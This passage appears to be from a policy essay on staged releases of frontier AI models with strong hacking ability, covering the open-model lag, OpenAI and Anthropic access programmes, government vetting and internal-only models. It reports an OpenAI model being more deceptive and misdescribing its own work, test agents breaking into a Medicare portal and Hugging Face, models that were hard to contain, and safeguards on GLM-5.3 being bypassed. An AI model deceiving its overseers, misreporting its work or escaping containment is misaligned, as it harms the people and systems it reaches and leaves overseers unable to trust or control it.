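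Estimates of the lag vary even more outside hacking. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months in general ability for the first part of 2026. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (3 December), Sebastian Raschka used scores from the Artificial Analysis index to calculate that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best closed models and that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was about six months behind. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb used the same index and found recent gaps of about two to three and a half months.

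Much of the difference comes from the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open models lagged by four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, deliberately or not, but not on private ones. The private tests may also happen to cover skills that open models lack.

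The measured lag also depends on which ability is tested. CAISI matched GLM-5.2's hacking ability to a model from February 2026 and its overall ability to one from December 2025. GLM-5.2 came out in June, so by these tests it was about four months behind in hacking and six overall. Epoch's figures for other models instead show a longer lag in hacking than in general ability.

Raschka's calculation also compares open models only with closed models that the public can use. This makes sense for someone choosing a model to buy, but it understates the head start over open models, which begins when the first approved group gets access to a closed model. Mythos Preview's partners got access about two months before the public got a model of the same class. If open models were three months behind the public closed models, those partners would have had a head start of about five months.

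For hacking, four to seven months is a reasonable planning figure for the lag between closed and open models, which AISI treats as time for defenders to prepare. AISI also warns that it can't predict from its results whether open models will soon match the unusually large jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April. A single release can quickly change the gap. In July, the US and UK institutes found that Moonshot's Kimi K3 couldn't produce the most severe kind of exploit in any of 41 tasks, while the strongest closed models, with safeguards off, did so in an average of 20. Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 the next month.

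### OpenAI's programmes and launches

OpenAI chose a much larger approved group than Anthropic did. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI was expanding Trusted Access for Cyber, its programme for people who defend computer systems, to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. They could apply for GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 with extra training for defensive work and fewer refusals. OpenAI handled GPT-Rosalind, its model for biological research, similarly.

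OpenAI recommended the ordinary GPT-5.5 with trusted access for most teams and offered GPT-5.5-Cyber for more specialised work. Approved users still face limits on requests that could do real damage. The programme reaches many defenders whom a list of 50 organisations leaves out, but it also makes mistakes in vetting more likely. If one approved account in 1,000 belongs to an impostor, a programme with 50 accounts will probably have none, while one with 5,000 will have about five. Anthropic has since started a similar programme for security professionals, the Cyber Verification Program.

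OpenAI meant GPT-5.6 Sol for everyone but limited access at first. On 26 June 2026, it opened the model to about 20 partners, each approved by the US government, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 Sol to 20 government-approved partners in restricted preview*. OpenAI sent names to the government, which gave feedback. It expected to extend the list the following week, and it opened the model to the public on 9 July.

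Those 13 days were too short to give partners a useful head start on software repairs. At Anthropic's two-week average for repairs, even a partner that found a serious flaw on the first day would have finished fixing it a day after the public launch, and its users would still have had to install the fix. But the public version had filters, so attackers did not automatically get an equivalent tool on 9 July. Many partners may also have had similar tools already.

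The time before the wider release was better suited to testing safeguards. Roytburg and Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model* that OpenAI had already used 700,000 GPU hours to attack its own system and planned two more weeks of attacks by people before then. In the company's tests, Sol found possible starting points for attacks on Firefox and Chrome but didn't produce a working exploit, so OpenAI rated it below "Critical", a danger threshold in its safety framework.

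OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September and widened access within days. A few days may be enough to notice that a filter is blocking half of all ordinary requests, or that customers can easily get round it, but defenders can't repair much in that time.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model had failed internal safety tests. *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that it was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and sometimes described its own work inaccurately. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it was less lazy than its predecessor but "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorization".

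This is good evidence that a leading developer will sometimes give up a launch for safety reasons, especially since OpenAI's developer conference was approaching. But OpenAI stopped before the first step, on the basis of its own tests, when no customer had the model and GPT-6 Astra was less than four weeks old. Withdrawing a model from thousands of paying businesses because a small group of users had found something worrying would be harder. That situation has not come up in any of OpenAI's staged launches.

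Even Zhipu staged the release of GLM-5.3. According to the business news site KrASIA, it delayed publishing the weights for about two weeks while vetted security partners tested the model, and at first limited the most sensitive hacking functions to selected partners and verified users. In simulated tests, however, Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques that failed against Claude models with their safeguards on.

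### Who gets in, and who decides

Some critics think restricting access no longer achieves much. In June, Uren (2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that freely available models had caught up with restricted ones. Saxe went further in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, arguing that attackers could now run a strong model unmonitored while defenders had lost access to the best one.

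The argument for wider release is strongest once an equivalent model is available, because the restriction then hampers only people who obey it. Before then, a few months of restricted access are valuable to anyone who can fix software quickly. A developer should therefore widen access for defenders as an open equivalent approaches, even if it keeps the filters on for the public. Otherwise, the filters can block defenders too. When Hugging Face investigated the break-in by OpenAI's agents, US models refused to help, so the company used GLM-5.2, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

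Small defenders have particular reason to complain about limited releases. In a thread on OpenAI's user forum titled *Introducing GPT-5.6 series*, one developer asked how to get early access without working for a Fortune 500 company or being famous. Glasswing's first partners were mostly large organisations. The programme later added about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body. This is a real improvement, but it still leaves out most countries and nearly all small companies.

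Supporters can reply that a repair protects people who never had access to the model. When wolfSSL's maintainers fix a flaw, anyone in any country who installs the update benefits. This argument is much weaker for uses that don't involve shared software. One of Glasswing's partner banks used Mythos Preview to stop a fraudulent transfer of $1.5 million, which did not help banks outside the programme. A partner's scan of its own private code also doesn't help a rival with different code.

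Choosing the partners gives a developer some power over other companies' fortunes. The developer can favour its customers or investors, or leave out a competitor. Anthropic had a defensible reason to start with organisations whose software many others depend on, and checking thousands of applicants would have used up part of the head start. But publishing the selection criteria would take little effort. A rejected hospital or electricity company could then show that it met them, and outsiders could check whether the list of partners matched the stated purpose.

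A restricted launch is also good advertising. Schneier called Glasswing "a fantastic PR move" and denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding vulnerabilities. He is right about the publicity, because a company that calls its product too powerful to sell gets attention that ordinary advertising can't buy. But his denial goes too far, since AISI found in its tests that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen. A developer can benefit from a warning that is also true. Independent tests before the announcement and prompt figures on repairs would make it easier to tell a real warning from mere publicity.

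Government selection has also drawn criticism. OpenAI wrote that it accepted the limits on GPT-5.6 as a short-term step, but that such a process should not become the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from users. Jonathan Iwry, of the Wharton Accountable AI Lab, called the government's approach "effectively a backdoor licensing regime", and Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticised an informal system "with no consistent rules or firm boundaries on state power". Roytburg and Nolan add that a company disadvantaged by such a decision would have no published criteria to cite and nowhere to appeal.

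There is a case for giving the government some say in who gets early access, because it may know that an applicant works for a foreign spy agency when the developer doesn't, and a company eager for customers has a reason to overlook warning signs. This justifies a right to object to particular applicants, with reasons and a deadline, but not a general power to approve the customer list. The GPT-5.6 preview lasted less than two weeks, so the harm to excluded customers was small, but the same process would be much harder to defend if it kept them out for months.

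Outsiders have reportedly gained unauthorised access to Mythos, so limiting a model to approved users doesn't guarantee that only they will use it. The developer can still close a misused account, whereas Zhipu can't cut off someone who has a copy of GLM-5.3.

### Keeping models inside the company

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at both companies no longer believed their strongest internal models could be released safely. These models were far more powerful than the companies' public ones and had been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Staff were debating whether to go beyond limited releases and keep future frontier models for internal use only. Some thought the problems were fixable, while others wanted to stop training.

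OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back, but that keeping a model internal does not make it safe.

Events earlier in the year support Anthropic on this. One of OpenAI's test agents got into an Australian government Medicare portal in June, and others broke into Hugging Face in July. The public wasn't using those models. They did the damage during testing, because OpenAI had connected them to tools and failed to contain them. An unreleased model could also sabotage its developer's research, as METR had warned in its report on GPT-5, and fewer outsiders would be there to notice.

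Limited release removes some risks. If a model has no public accounts, criminals can't trick it and rivals can't copy its replies. Limiting its users and its connections to other computers is an obvious precaution when developers can't yet control it. The developer still has to protect the weights from theft and restrict what the model can do inside the company.

An internal model could also help some defenders. Anthropic's staff used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the maintainers didn't need access to the model to receive the reports. Banks, hospitals and software companies with private code could get such help only by handing over their code or using the model themselves. If the developer never gives them access, and an open-weight equivalent appears six months later, they will have to start their repairs on the day attackers get the tool.
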